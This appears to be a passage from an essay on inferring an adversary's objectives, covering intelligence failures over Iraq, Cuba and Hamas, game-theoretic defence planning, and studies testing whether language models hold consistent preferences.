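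Helfont describes another possible motive. In 1991 Saddam gave the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, which also protected him against coups. The inspectors later wanted to investigate its activities. By then the United States had tried to organise a coup, and its intelligence agencies had penetrated the inspection programme. Saddam could not open the organisation to inspectors without exposing his protection to people who wanted to remove him.

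*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings, argues that he feared each new admission would bring more punishment. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. If sanctions would continue whatever he did, cooperating with the inspectors was a dominated option, because refusing would at least spare him the intrusion. The chapter rejects the view that he was simply irrational, because he and his advisers recognised the threats against them and wanted relief.

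Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, also finds that Iraq's leaders were stuck, because both further revelations and further denials made it unlikely that sanctions would end. She adds that the leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates, so some of Iraq's contradictory behaviour may have resulted from disorder rather than policy.

We would expect a leader who was bluffing Iran to hint that he still had weapons, and one who feared punishment to admit only what the inspectors already knew. Iraq's record fits the second explanation better. In 1995, for example, Iraq made important new disclosures after Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and could tell foreign governments about them.

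The evidence that Saddam used doubts about his weapons to deter Iran comes mainly from interviews with prisoners, including Saddam himself, who, Duelfer warns, was trying to shape how history would see him. His fear of Iran is much better documented, since most of his ground forces faced the Iranian border throughout the sanctions years, but that fear does not show that he was bluffing. The records give more support to two other fears, of a coup and of further punishment, and he may well have had both. If so, American analysts were right that the United States was on his mind, but they overlooked how dangerous it was for him to cooperate.

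### Why Khrushchev risked putting missiles in Cuba

In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Aerial photographs taken on 14 October proved them wrong. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA board responsible for the estimate, explains how it went wrong in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964).

The analysts had almost no direct evidence about missiles, so they reasoned from what the Soviet leaders seemed to want. They concluded that the Soviet Union was sending arms to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They noted that missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but also that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. A communist government in Cuba outraged Americans, and the Soviet leaders must have known it. The analysts therefore expected them to avoid the dangerous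 step of placing missiles there.

The weak point was the assumption about what Soviet leaders knew. Kent suggests that they had watched the United States accept the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and setbacks in Laos, and had concluded that its resolve was weakening. If so, they resembled a courier who takes the bridge because she wrongly thinks it is unlikely to close. Suppose the missiles were worth 10 to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, if the United States accepted them, and −20 if it forced him to remove them. If p is the chance of being forced, sending the missiles has an expected utility of:

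10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

This is positive if p is below 1/3. An American analyst who put p at 0.9 would expect Khrushchev to hold back, but if Khrushchev put it at 0.2, he would go ahead. They could agree on every other number and both calculate correctly.

Kent writes that his board failed to predict the Soviet decision because it "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He takes some comfort in the fact that the United States reacted as strongly as his analysts had expected. But the analysts had to predict what Soviet leaders would do, which depended on how those leaders expected the United States to react, even if that expectation was wrong.

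The board's reasoning also had a gap unrelated to Soviet beliefs. Kent says the board did not go on to argue that the Soviet leaders might see long-range missiles as an even stronger way to deter an attack on Castro. Missiles could therefore serve the objective that the analysts had attributed to Moscow. Whether Khrushchev made a mistake also depends on this objective. President Kennedy ended the crisis partly by assuring Khrushchev that the United States would not invade Cuba and by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev took an enormous risk and lost his missiles in Cuba, but Castro stayed in power.

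Some critics told Kent he should have tried harder to see the world through Soviet eyes. He replied that his experts had always tried to, and that it was easy to do badly. One intelligence service had set up an imitation Kremlin staff that included former communists. Their solutions to Soviet problems were impeccably Marxist, but Kent thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored them. The group had worked out what followed from an ideology instead of what the Soviet leaders would do.

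Kent thought studying what information reached Soviet leaders would be more useful. He suspected that they trusted stolen documents more than their own ambassador, who could have learned about the American mood from newspapers and the radio. He had no proof, but his suspicion suggests a way to investigate an adversary's beliefs separately from its aims. Smith (2007) revisits Kent's defence in *The Perils of Analysis* and concludes that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

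### What Hamas's restraint did not show

Kent's board had taken Soviet caution in earlier crises as evidence that the Soviet Union would be cautious in Cuba. The Israeli army made a similar inference about Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people, the army believed that Hamas was deterred, did not want a large war, and could be kept quiet partly by improving economic conditions in Gaza, according to inquiries into its failures that it published in 2025.

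Hamas's recent behaviour seemed to support this view. When Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023, Hamas largely stayed out. The Israeli army had obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale invasion but had not treated it as a realistic threat.

An organisation that wanted to avoid war would have stayed out of those rounds of fighting. So would one that was saving its forces for a larger attack and wanted to look harmless until then. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Hamas wants quiet and a 20% chance that it is preparing a major attack, and that in either case it would stay out of a minor conflict nine times in ten. When it stays out, the chance that it wants quiet is:

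(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.8

The analyst has learned nothing about which aim Hamas has, and would learn nothing from ten more examples of the same restraint. To tell the two aims apart, the analyst needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other, such as fighters rehearsing an assault on the border fence.

An adversary can also mistake restraint for preparation for an attack. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans meant to reassure China, but the Chinese participants were alarmed because they thought the carrier was now harder to hit and ideally placed to launch an attack. This was only one exercise, but the Chinese reading was reasonable because the new position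 suited either purpose. The Americans had assumed that their purpose was obvious.

### The leader's objective and the state's

Analysts often ask what "Egypt" or "Iraq" wants, when one person makes the decision and that person's interests differ from the country's. The American estimate of May 1973 warned that Sadat could create such an atmosphere of crisis that doing nothing would seem more dangerous to his hold on power than going to war. A war could therefore be bad for Egypt and still be the safer choice for Sadat. Two weeks after the fighting began, the CIA reported that the war had greatly strengthened his political position.

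Saddam Hussein's aims largely determined Iraq's policy. Duelfer ranks survival first among Saddam's priorities, ahead of ending sanctions. Sanctions devastated ordinary Iraqis, and Saddam used their suffering to argue that the sanctions should be lifted. An analyst who judged his decisions by their effect on Iraqis' welfare would find them dreadful, but might learn little about what he would do next.

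Kent thought a foreign leader's behaviour was fairly predictable if the leader was in his right mind, well informed, and aware of his country's traditions and generally accepted interests. The leader also had to be unable to decide on a whim, if only because he had to discuss the matter with advisers. These conditions tend to keep a leader's choices close to the objective that foreigners attribute to the state.

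Saddam discouraged dissent in Iraq, and his advisers feared him. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, his ministers recommended that Iraq condemn the terrorists and offer condolences, because they worried that silence would associate Iraq with al-Qaeda. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam refused because the United States had never apologised for the hardships it had caused the Iraqi people. A foreign analyst who judged Iraq's interests the way its ministers did would have wrongly predicted that Iraq would condemn the attacks.

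The same issue arises in democracies. In *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* (2026), Lauren Sukin and Samuel Seitz argue that a nuclear threat depends on a leader's willingness to carry it out as well as on the weapons. Jeremy Corbyn, who led the British opposition from 2015 to 2020, said he would not authorise the use of nuclear weapons as prime minister. His election would have made a British threat less believable without any change to the arsenal. In Sukin and Seitz's survey experiment, public opinion affected how people interpreted nuclear signals, particularly those from democracies. This is evidence about how the public judges threats, and governments may judge them differently.

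### Rational but not reasonable

The American defence strategist Keith Payne distinguishes being rational from being reasonable, which people often confuse. In *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001), he calls leaders rational if they connect their choices to their goals in light of what they know, and reasonable if an observer finds their goals and behaviour sensible by the observer's own standards. Parfit's man who ignores pain he will feel on future Tuesdays could be rational in Payne's sense, but few people would call him reasonable.

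Confusing an adversary's goals with its ability to plan can lead to opposite mistakes. An official who finds the goals bizarre may conclude that the adversary can't plan, and so underestimate it. Another official who sees careful planning may conclude that the adversary must want normal things and fear normal punishments. Kissinger's remark about 1973 describes a version of this second mistake, because American officials had defined rationality to include their own view of what is worth fighting for.

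A threat deters an adversary only if he would rather give up the forbidden action than suffer the punishment. If a leader cares more about revenge than about staying alive, a threat to kill him may not stop him from taking revenge, however well he reasons, although a threat to something he values more than revenge might. Knowing that he is rational therefore does little to help officials who don't know what he values.

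A Western analyst who understands what Arabs or Russians generally consider reasonable can still misjudge a particular leader. When Saddam refused to send condolences in 2001, even most of his own ministers were dissatisfied, though they had lived under his rule for decades. To predict his decision, an analyst would have needed to know about Saddam in particular.

### Should analysts assume that adversaries are rational?

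Schelling defends the assumption of rationality as a productive way to build a theory, because it lets analysts put themselves in an adversary's position and work out which moves would make sense. He calls the result a benchmark, and accepts that it may be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature.

A benchmark can be useful even when it gives the wrong answer. Because Kent's board had reasoned step by step from Soviet aims to Soviet actions, he could later find the step that had probably failed. If the analysts had simply called Khrushchev reckless, they would have had no reason to ask which reports he was reading. But people can forget that the benchmark is an assumption. Israeli analysts in 1973 also had a clear chain of reasoning, but they used it to dismiss evidence that should have made them question it.

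The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that states are usually rational. They judge a decision by how the government reached it, not by how it turned out. They call a decision rational if policymakers based it on a credible theory of international politics and deliberated properly. By this standard, they count Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor as rational, although it led to a disastrous defeat, and the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as not rational.

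Under this approach, as in Simon's account of procedural rationality, a decision is not foolish just because it failed. A government can deliberate carefully and still lose because of bad luck or missing information. It is also harder for analysts to make any behaviour look rational by inventing an objective for it, because they have to show which theory policymakers held and how they discussed it.

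But outsiders rarely see these discussions in time. Researchers could listen to Saddam's meetings only after the invasion, which better information might have prevented. "Credible" is also a loose standard, because a theory can have respectable defenders and still be false. And a government that deliberates carefully may be pursuing a goal that outsiders haven't guessed, so they may correctly judge it rational and still be unable to predict what it will do.

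Another objection is that analysts can always supply an objective after the event, just as an observer can find one for the twitching robot. Kissinger's changing view of Sadat is an example. When Sadat came to power in 1970, most of the officials with Kissinger and President Nixon did not expect him to last. The Cairo Review (2023) reports that Kissinger, in a book published half a century later, wrote that Sadat had attacked in 1973 "to transform the situation psychologically" and so make a lasting peace possible. By then Kissinger knew that Sadat had visited Jerusalem in 1977 and signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979. If Sadat had spent those years preparing for another war, a historian could just as easily have said that he had wanted revenge.

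The American estimate of May 1973 is better evidence of Sadat's aims because it predates the war, and events could have contradicted it. If Egypt had waited for aircraft that could attack Israel's airfields, the Israeli conception would have looked correct. But the estimate supports a narrower claim than Kissinger's. It shows that Sadat had a motive to fight for a settlement he could tolerate, not that he had already decided to make peace.

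## How can one plan against an adversary whose objective is unknown?

An official who can't tell whether a rival wants a settlement or revenge still has to decide how to protect the country. One approach is to list the aims the rival might have, give each a probability, and choose the policy with the lowest expected harm.

### Threaten or harden?

Suppose a defender faces an adversary that may or may not fear punishment. A threat costs 1 and stops a fearful adversary, but not a fearless one. Hardening the target costs 3 and stops both. A successful attack costs the defender 20. If p is the probability that the adversary is fearless, the expected costs are:

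- threat: 1 + 20p
- hardening: 3

The threat is better only if p is below 10%. If p is 15%, the threat would work 85% of the time but still be the worse choice, with an expected loss of 4.

A defender who could find out which adversary it faced would threaten a fearful one and harden the target against a fearless one. Its expected cost would be (1 − p) + 3p, or 1 + 2p. When p is 10%, this is 1.2 instead of 3, so the information is worth 1.8. When p is close to 0 or 1, the information is worth almost nothing, because the defender already knows what to do.

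The calculation assumes that a fearful adversary always responds to the threat. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that a deterrent strategy works only if potential adversaries understand and recognise it. It must also treat those who hold back better than those who don't, since an adversary that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. If a fearful adversary misses or disbelieves the threat one time in ten, the threat has an expected loss of at least 3 even when p is zero, and hardening is never worse than the threat.

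### Harsanyi's types

The example leaves out what the adversary believes about the defender. An adversary may doubt that the defender would carry out a threat, and the defender then has to guess how strong those doubts are. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) describes how such guesses lead to further guesses. Suppose firms A and B are setting prices, and neither knows the other's costs. A's best price depends on what A believes about B's costs, on what A believes B believes about A's costs, and so on without end.

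Harsanyi's solution is to treat each player as one of several possible types. A type specifies a utility function and a set of beliefs about the other players. An imagined lottery picks everyone's type before the game begins. Each player sees only its own type, but all know the lottery's odds, so each can calculate how likely the others' types are. This single probability distribution replaces the endless series of guesses. Types can also represent doubts about what an adversary can do, because a strategy it can't use is equivalent to one that would give it a terrible payoff.

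The method only helps if the list of possible adversaries includes the real one. Israeli analysts in 1973 would have gained little from more precise odds if their list still left out an Egypt willing to start a war it could not win. The simplest version also requires the players to agree on the odds of the lottery, which hostile governments may not do. Harsanyi extends the theory to players who disagree, but the defender then has to estimate what odds the adversary assigns as well as its own.

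The calculations can also be very hard. Suppose a security force commits to a patrol schedule, and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that finding the best schedule against several possible types of attacker is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The basic version, with one known type, does not have this difficulty.

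### A small chance of an unusual player

A type can affect the outcome even when it is unlikely and the real player is of another type. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows this with two players, here called Ruth and Carl, who play the same game for a known number of rounds. In each round they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are one set that fits the paper's conditions.

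| | Carl cooperates | Carl defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 1 each | Ruth −1, Carl 1.5 |
| Ruth defects | Ruth 1.5, Carl −1 | 0 each |

In the last round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both will therefore defect in that round regardless of what happened earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so two players who know each other to be rational defect throughout and earn nothing. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for a while and earn more.

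Now suppose Carl thinks there is a small probability δ that Ruth can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying his previous move. Ruth is actually an ordinary player. If she defects after Carl has cooperated, he learns that she is ordinary and both defect from then on, so she gets 1.5 at most. If she imitates tit-for-tat instead, Carl has a reason to keep cooperating. With n rounds left, he can expect at least δn − 1 by cooperating until she first defects and then defecting himself.

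Let a be the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates, and b the payoff for cooperating with someone who defects. Kreps and colleagues prove that Ruth will certainly play tit-for-tat as long as the number of rounds left is greater than:

(2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ

With the payoffs above and δ at 10%, this is 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Ruth therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 928. In a game of 10,000 rounds, only her behaviour in the last 72 is still in doubt. The bound is loose, so cooperation may last longer.

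Carl learns nothing about Ruth's type during those 928 rounds, because both types behave the same way. His estimate stays at 10%, like that of the analyst who watched Hamas stay out of minor conflicts. Even if he knows that she is ordinary, she will still play tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, as long as she isn't certain that he knows. He will pretend to be deceived, because he benefits from her cooperation.

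In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this model in an experiment and concluded that it seemed to predict people's behaviour well.

A planner can't use this result just by assuming a 1% chance that the adversary is irrational, because the prediction depends on the kind of irrationality. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that a tiny chance of meeting a suitable irrational type can support a very wide range of outcomes in a long game. Suppose there is a small chance of meeting players who insist that Ruth defect every fourth round while Carl always cooperates, and who defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. Ordinary players may then follow the pattern for most of the game. Ruth averages 1.125 a round and Carl 0.5, though each would average 1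 if both always cooperated. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest asking which types are plausible and rejecting predictions that need implausible ones.

### Attackers who sometimes choose badly

An attacker may have a familiar objective but pursue it imperfectly. Quantal response is a model in which better options are more likely but not certain. If an attacker expects utility Uᵢ from target i, the probability that it chooses that target is:

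qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

λ represents the attacker's skill, as β did for the mouse looking for cheese. An attacker with λ = 0 chooses at random. If one target is worth one point more than another, the attacker is exp(λ) times as likely to choose it, or about 1.7 times as likely when λ is 0.55.

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested the model with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that three had guards. The screen showed the chance of a guard at each gate, the reward for success and the penalty for being caught. At one gate, the chance of a guard was 59%, the reward was 8 and the penalty was 3, so attacking it was worth an average of 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51 points.

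The researchers used seven sets of payoffs and had 80 to 91 people play each version of the game. Players received 50 cents, plus or minus a cent for each point they won or lost. Guard schedules designed for a quantal attacker gave the defender a higher average score than a schedule designed for a perfect maximiser, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the seven sets.

It is risky to assume that an attacker will not make poor choices. One gate offered attackers a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. Two other planning methods guarded it at most 5% of the time because they assumed a nearly rational attacker would find it too unattractive. About 10% of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points for each successful attack there.

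### Was it noise or a different objective?

Quantal response still depends on knowing what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker wants publicity, so he always chooses the gate with the most cameras, which is also the one worth the fewest points. An analyst who assumes he wants points, and doesn't allow λ to be negative, will estimate λ at zero and predict that he is equally likely to choose any gate, even though his choice is perfectly predictable.

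Something similar, though less extreme, seems to have happened in the gate game. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues had proposed a method called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose from the attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. In its standard setting, if an attacker picks a gate worth two points less to him than his best one, the defender loses at most two points compared with what she expected. MATCH beat the quantal method when the two were compared on more than 100 sets of payoffs.

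Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the quantal method was using the wrong utility function. They kept the random element but replaced expected value with a weighted sum of three numbers on the screen:

score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is a negative number, so a larger one lowers the score. Under this formula, an extra 10 percentage points of guarding deters players as much as a reward about 2.7 points smaller, whatever they stand to win or lose at that gate. This is an odd way to evaluate a gamble, but it described the players much better than the original model did. In a test on 100 sets of payoffs, the revised model's predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of the sets, compared with 8% for the original.

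Across these experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. Nguyen and colleagues compared the revised method with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs in four situations. The table counts only statistically significant wins.

| Attackers and game | Revised method won | MATCH won | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 3 | 13 |
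| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They came closer than the online workers to maximising expected value, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. The revised method still did better than a plan for a perfect maximiser in all 22 sets, significantly so in 19. Its advantage over MATCH was smaller against the experts, probably in part because its weights came from other people's choices. In the larger game, estimating new weights from 388 choices restored most of the advantage.

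These results are useful for modelling how people choose, but less useful when their aims are unknown. The experimenters largely supplied the objective by paying the players for points. A planner would have to infer a real attacker's objective from other evidence.

Recent simulations suggest that allowing for an attacker's mistakes can help a defender even if the details are wrong. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies defenders who place decoys in a computer network. The standard analysis assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between two targets will choose the one the defender prefers. Suppose two servers are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender loses 2 if one is attacked and 8 if the other is. The standard analysis gives a loss of 2, but a quantal attacker is equally likely to choose either server, so the expected loss is 5.

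Such ties are common because networks contain identical machines and the standard method tends to produce ties as it searches for the best plan. In one simulated network, five targets tied and the standard analysis overstated the defender's result by about half a point. In another, nine tied and the error was about 17 points. Plans for a quantal attacker did better in all 144 scenarios where the defender had misjudged the attacker, including those with the wrong λ or decision rule. Across the study, the gains ranged from 46% to 175%. The most damaging attacker was moderately confused, with λ near 0.5, rather than flawless. An attacker with a different objective altogether would be a harder test.

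### Planning for the worst case

A defender can also plan without assuming anything about what the adversary wants by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The defender still needs to know what the adversary could do and how much harm each action would cause.

Suppose one guard protects two gates, and a successful attack costs the defender 9 at gate A and 3 at gate B. If the guard is at A with probability x, the expected loss is 9(1 − x) from an attack on A and 3x from an attack on B. The maximin strategy sets x at 3/4, which makes these losses equal, so the defender expects to lose 2.25 whichever gate the adversary attacks. No other value of x guarantees a smaller expected loss.

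If the adversary wants to do as much harm as possible, this is the best the defender can do. But suppose the adversary only wants something stored behind gate B. A defender who knew this would keep the guard at B and lose nothing, while one who plans for the worst case still loses 2.25 on average.

The players in the gate game of Yang and colleagues wanted to earn points for themselves rather than make the defender lose as many as possible. Maximin gave the defender a lower average score than the quantal schedules in all seven sets of payoffs, but the defender's score usually varied least from one attacker to another under maximin, and the worst score was usually better than under the other methods.

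The loss can be much larger if the other side is not hostile. Myerson gives an example in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive.

| | Other player friendly | Other player aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 40 | 20 |

Each number is a player's own payoff, and the game is the same for both players. The worst result of being friendly is 0 and the worst result of being aggressive is 20, so a player who follows maximin is aggressive. If both players do this, each gets 20 when they could have had 50, even if neither wants to harm the other. A player who thinks the other will be friendly with probability q expects 50q from being friendly and 40q + 20(1 − q) from being aggressive, so being friendly has the higher expected payoff if q is above 2/3.

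Maximin can also lead to strange choices when the defender considers very unlikely adversaries. In the threat example, the worst-case loss from a threat is 21 and the loss from hardening is always 3, so a defender using maximin hardens the target. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance of an adversary that nothing can stop, the worst-case losses become 20 for doing nothing, 21 for threatening and 23 for hardening. The defender then does nothing, even if a fearless adversary that hardening would stop is quite likely. Anyone who uses maximin therefore has to judge which possibilities are too improbable to count.

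### Tolerating a few players with unknown aims

In many systems, a defender deals with a large group whose members mostly have familiar aims. Computer scientists have long designed networks that keep working when a limited number of machines behave arbitrarily, either because they are faulty or because someone has taken control of them. In 2006, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern combined this idea with game theory. Their definition covers a group of players who each have an agreed strategy, and it uses two numbers, k and t.

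- Resilience: if up to k players form a coalition and change their strategies together, none of them does better.
- Immunity: if up to t players do anything at all, none of the others ends up worse off than if everyone had followed the agreed strategies.

A set of strategies is a (k, t)-robust equilibrium if no t players can harm the others by deviating from it, and no coalition of k other players can gain by deviating, whatever those t players do. An ordinary equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, is the case where k is 1 and t is 0.

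For example, suppose nine depots hold copies of a delivery record and vote in public on which version is correct. The majority version becomes official, and the depots care only about which version that is. Two depots want to falsify the record for profit, and two others may vote in any way for unknown reasons. At most four votes are false, so the five honest votes decide the result. The two cheats gain nothing by lying, even if the two unpredictable depots help them, and the honest depots lose nothing. Voting honestly is therefore a (2, 2)-robust equilibrium. The designers don't need to know what the two unpredictable depots want, or even which ones they are.

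The method relies on the limits being right. If one attacker steals the passwords of five depots, the vote fails, though the designers may still count five separate players. The method also makes assumptions about the players outside the group of t. In secret sharing, one of the main applications Abraham and colleagues studied, people each hold part of a secret and must combine the parts to learn it. Their results assume that players would rather learn the secret than not.

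Immunity is also hard to achieve when there are few players. In Myerson's game, mutual friendliness is an equilibrium, but one aggressive player reduces the other's payoff from 50 to 0. Mutual aggression is immune, because a player who expected 20 gets 40 if the other turns out to be friendly. Insisting on immunity in this two-player game therefore leads to the same poor result as maximin. The nine depots can ignore one strange vote because the other eight outweigh it.

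### Choosing a method

A defender who can list the adversary's plausible aims rarely needs exact probabilities for them. In the threat example, two analysts who put the chance of a fearless adversary at 2% and 8% can both choose the threat. If their estimates are 5% and 30%, the threat has an expected cost of 2 or 7, while hardening costs 3. The threat is then either better than hardening by 1 or worse by 4, so hardening is the safer choice unless the defender has good reason to trust the lower estimate. This method considers the worst case only within the range of probabilities that the analysts take seriously, so a one-in-a-million adversary can't determine the choice.

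If the defender is mainly unsure how well the adversary chooses, records of similar adversaries' choices are valuable, as the new weights in the 24-gate game showed. A defender without such records might prefer MATCH, which uses an estimate of what attackers want but needs no estimate of how often they make mistakes. Maximin makes more sense when the defender knows little about the adversary's aims and could not survive the worst outcome. Robust equilibria suit systems with many participants, where the designers can limit how many one attacker controls.

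An adversary who seems to choose badly may be pursuing a different objective. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) analyses attackers who dislike uncertain payoffs. Suppose animals gather in the north of a park in wet years and in the south in dry years, and a poacher doesn't know which kind of year is coming. A poacher who cares only about the average catch has no reason to split his effort. One who dislikes risk will split it, because he can then expect some catch in either kind of year. A quantal model would attribute the scattered attacks to randomness, though the poacher planned them carefully.

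Sinha applied the model to data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. In the model, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed the best patrol schedule. A schedule that accounted for the attackers' attitude to risk could produce better results for the defender than one that ignored it. Sinha did not observe how real poachers responded to the new schedules. To look for evidence of why poachers scatter their attacks, rangers could compare years with and without a reliable weather forecast. A poacher who was hedging against the weather should concentrate on one area once he knows the forecast, while one who chooses carelessly will probably keep scattering his attacks.

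## Do AI systems act on one objective across tasks?

Researchers can put a language model, an AI program that writes replies to written prompts, through nearly the same situation a thousand times, which a ranger can't do with a poacher. They can repeat a question, change a single detail, and compare the model's answers with its conduct. As the twitching robot example showed, some utility function will fit anything a model does, so the useful test is whether an objective inferred from one kind of task predicts what the model will do in another.

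### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". Researchers call the ranking they infer from such answers a model's elicited preferences. Because an answer can depend on which option comes first, the team asked each question in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent.

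They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so each outcome gets a spread of utilities, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 1/2. The model should then choose x 84% of the time. If the mean of x rises to 2, it should choose x 98% of the time.

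These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle like Maurice's. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

They also checked whether the utilities predicted choices in open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. That is much better than guessing among several paintings, but a good ranking of a model's preferences still failed to predict its choice in more than a third of cases, even though the task was again to state a preference.

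In one result that attracted particular concern, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But an exchange rate this extreme need not reflect a strong preference. The method fits a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). If a is 0.2 and b₁ − b₂ is 0.46, the exchange rate is about ten to one, but with the variances used above, the model would choose the favoured country only 68% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal.

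### Improving one option step by step

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They turned outcomes from the earlier study into ladders of seven versions each, with the original in the middle. Each rung has more of whatever makes the outcome worth choosing than the rung below it. A ladder about press freedom, for example, might start with a country where the government licenses every newspaper and end with one where the courts protect reporters.

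The researchers kept 100 ladders on which another model, GPT-5.5, reliably agreed about the order of the rungs. They compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passes with a given ladder and comparison outcome if it never chooses a higher rung less often than the one below it.

Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%. But when shown two rungs of the same ladder side by side, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They resemble the students in Kim's example, who ranked two jobs differently depending on how the researchers asked.

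This test is strict because a single small dip makes the whole ladder fail for that comparison. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing the ladder outcome is 50% on one rung and 55% on the next. If its 20 answers on each rung were independent, the model would still choose the ladder outcome less often on the higher rung about three times in ten. Chance probably explains only part of the failures, because the models usually chose the same side nearly every time. Higher rungs tended to win more often, with a statistically significant trend in 77% of cases, but local reversals were frequent.

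The low rate of cycles in the earlier study is compatible with this. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually much farther apart in a model's ranking than neighbouring rungs are, so a small inconsistency won't change the order of the three.

The two studies' findings conflict more clearly on scale. The table shows pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

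| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning on, they were 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would contain more disagreement about freedom than about saving lives.

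### Two ways to ask about a price

Companies also use language models to work out what a customer wants. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for flight A and $460 for flight B. If A costs $350 and B costs $380, the traveller gains $50 from A and $80 from B. B's price could therefore rise by $30 before the two deals became equally good, and the model should give that figure if asked for it directly.

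Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, put both kinds of question to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described customers looking for flights, apartments or hotels, and asked each of 300 questions 15 times to average out most of the random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups and tested whether one set of dollar values could fit all the answers in a group. They ruled this out in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for the sixth.

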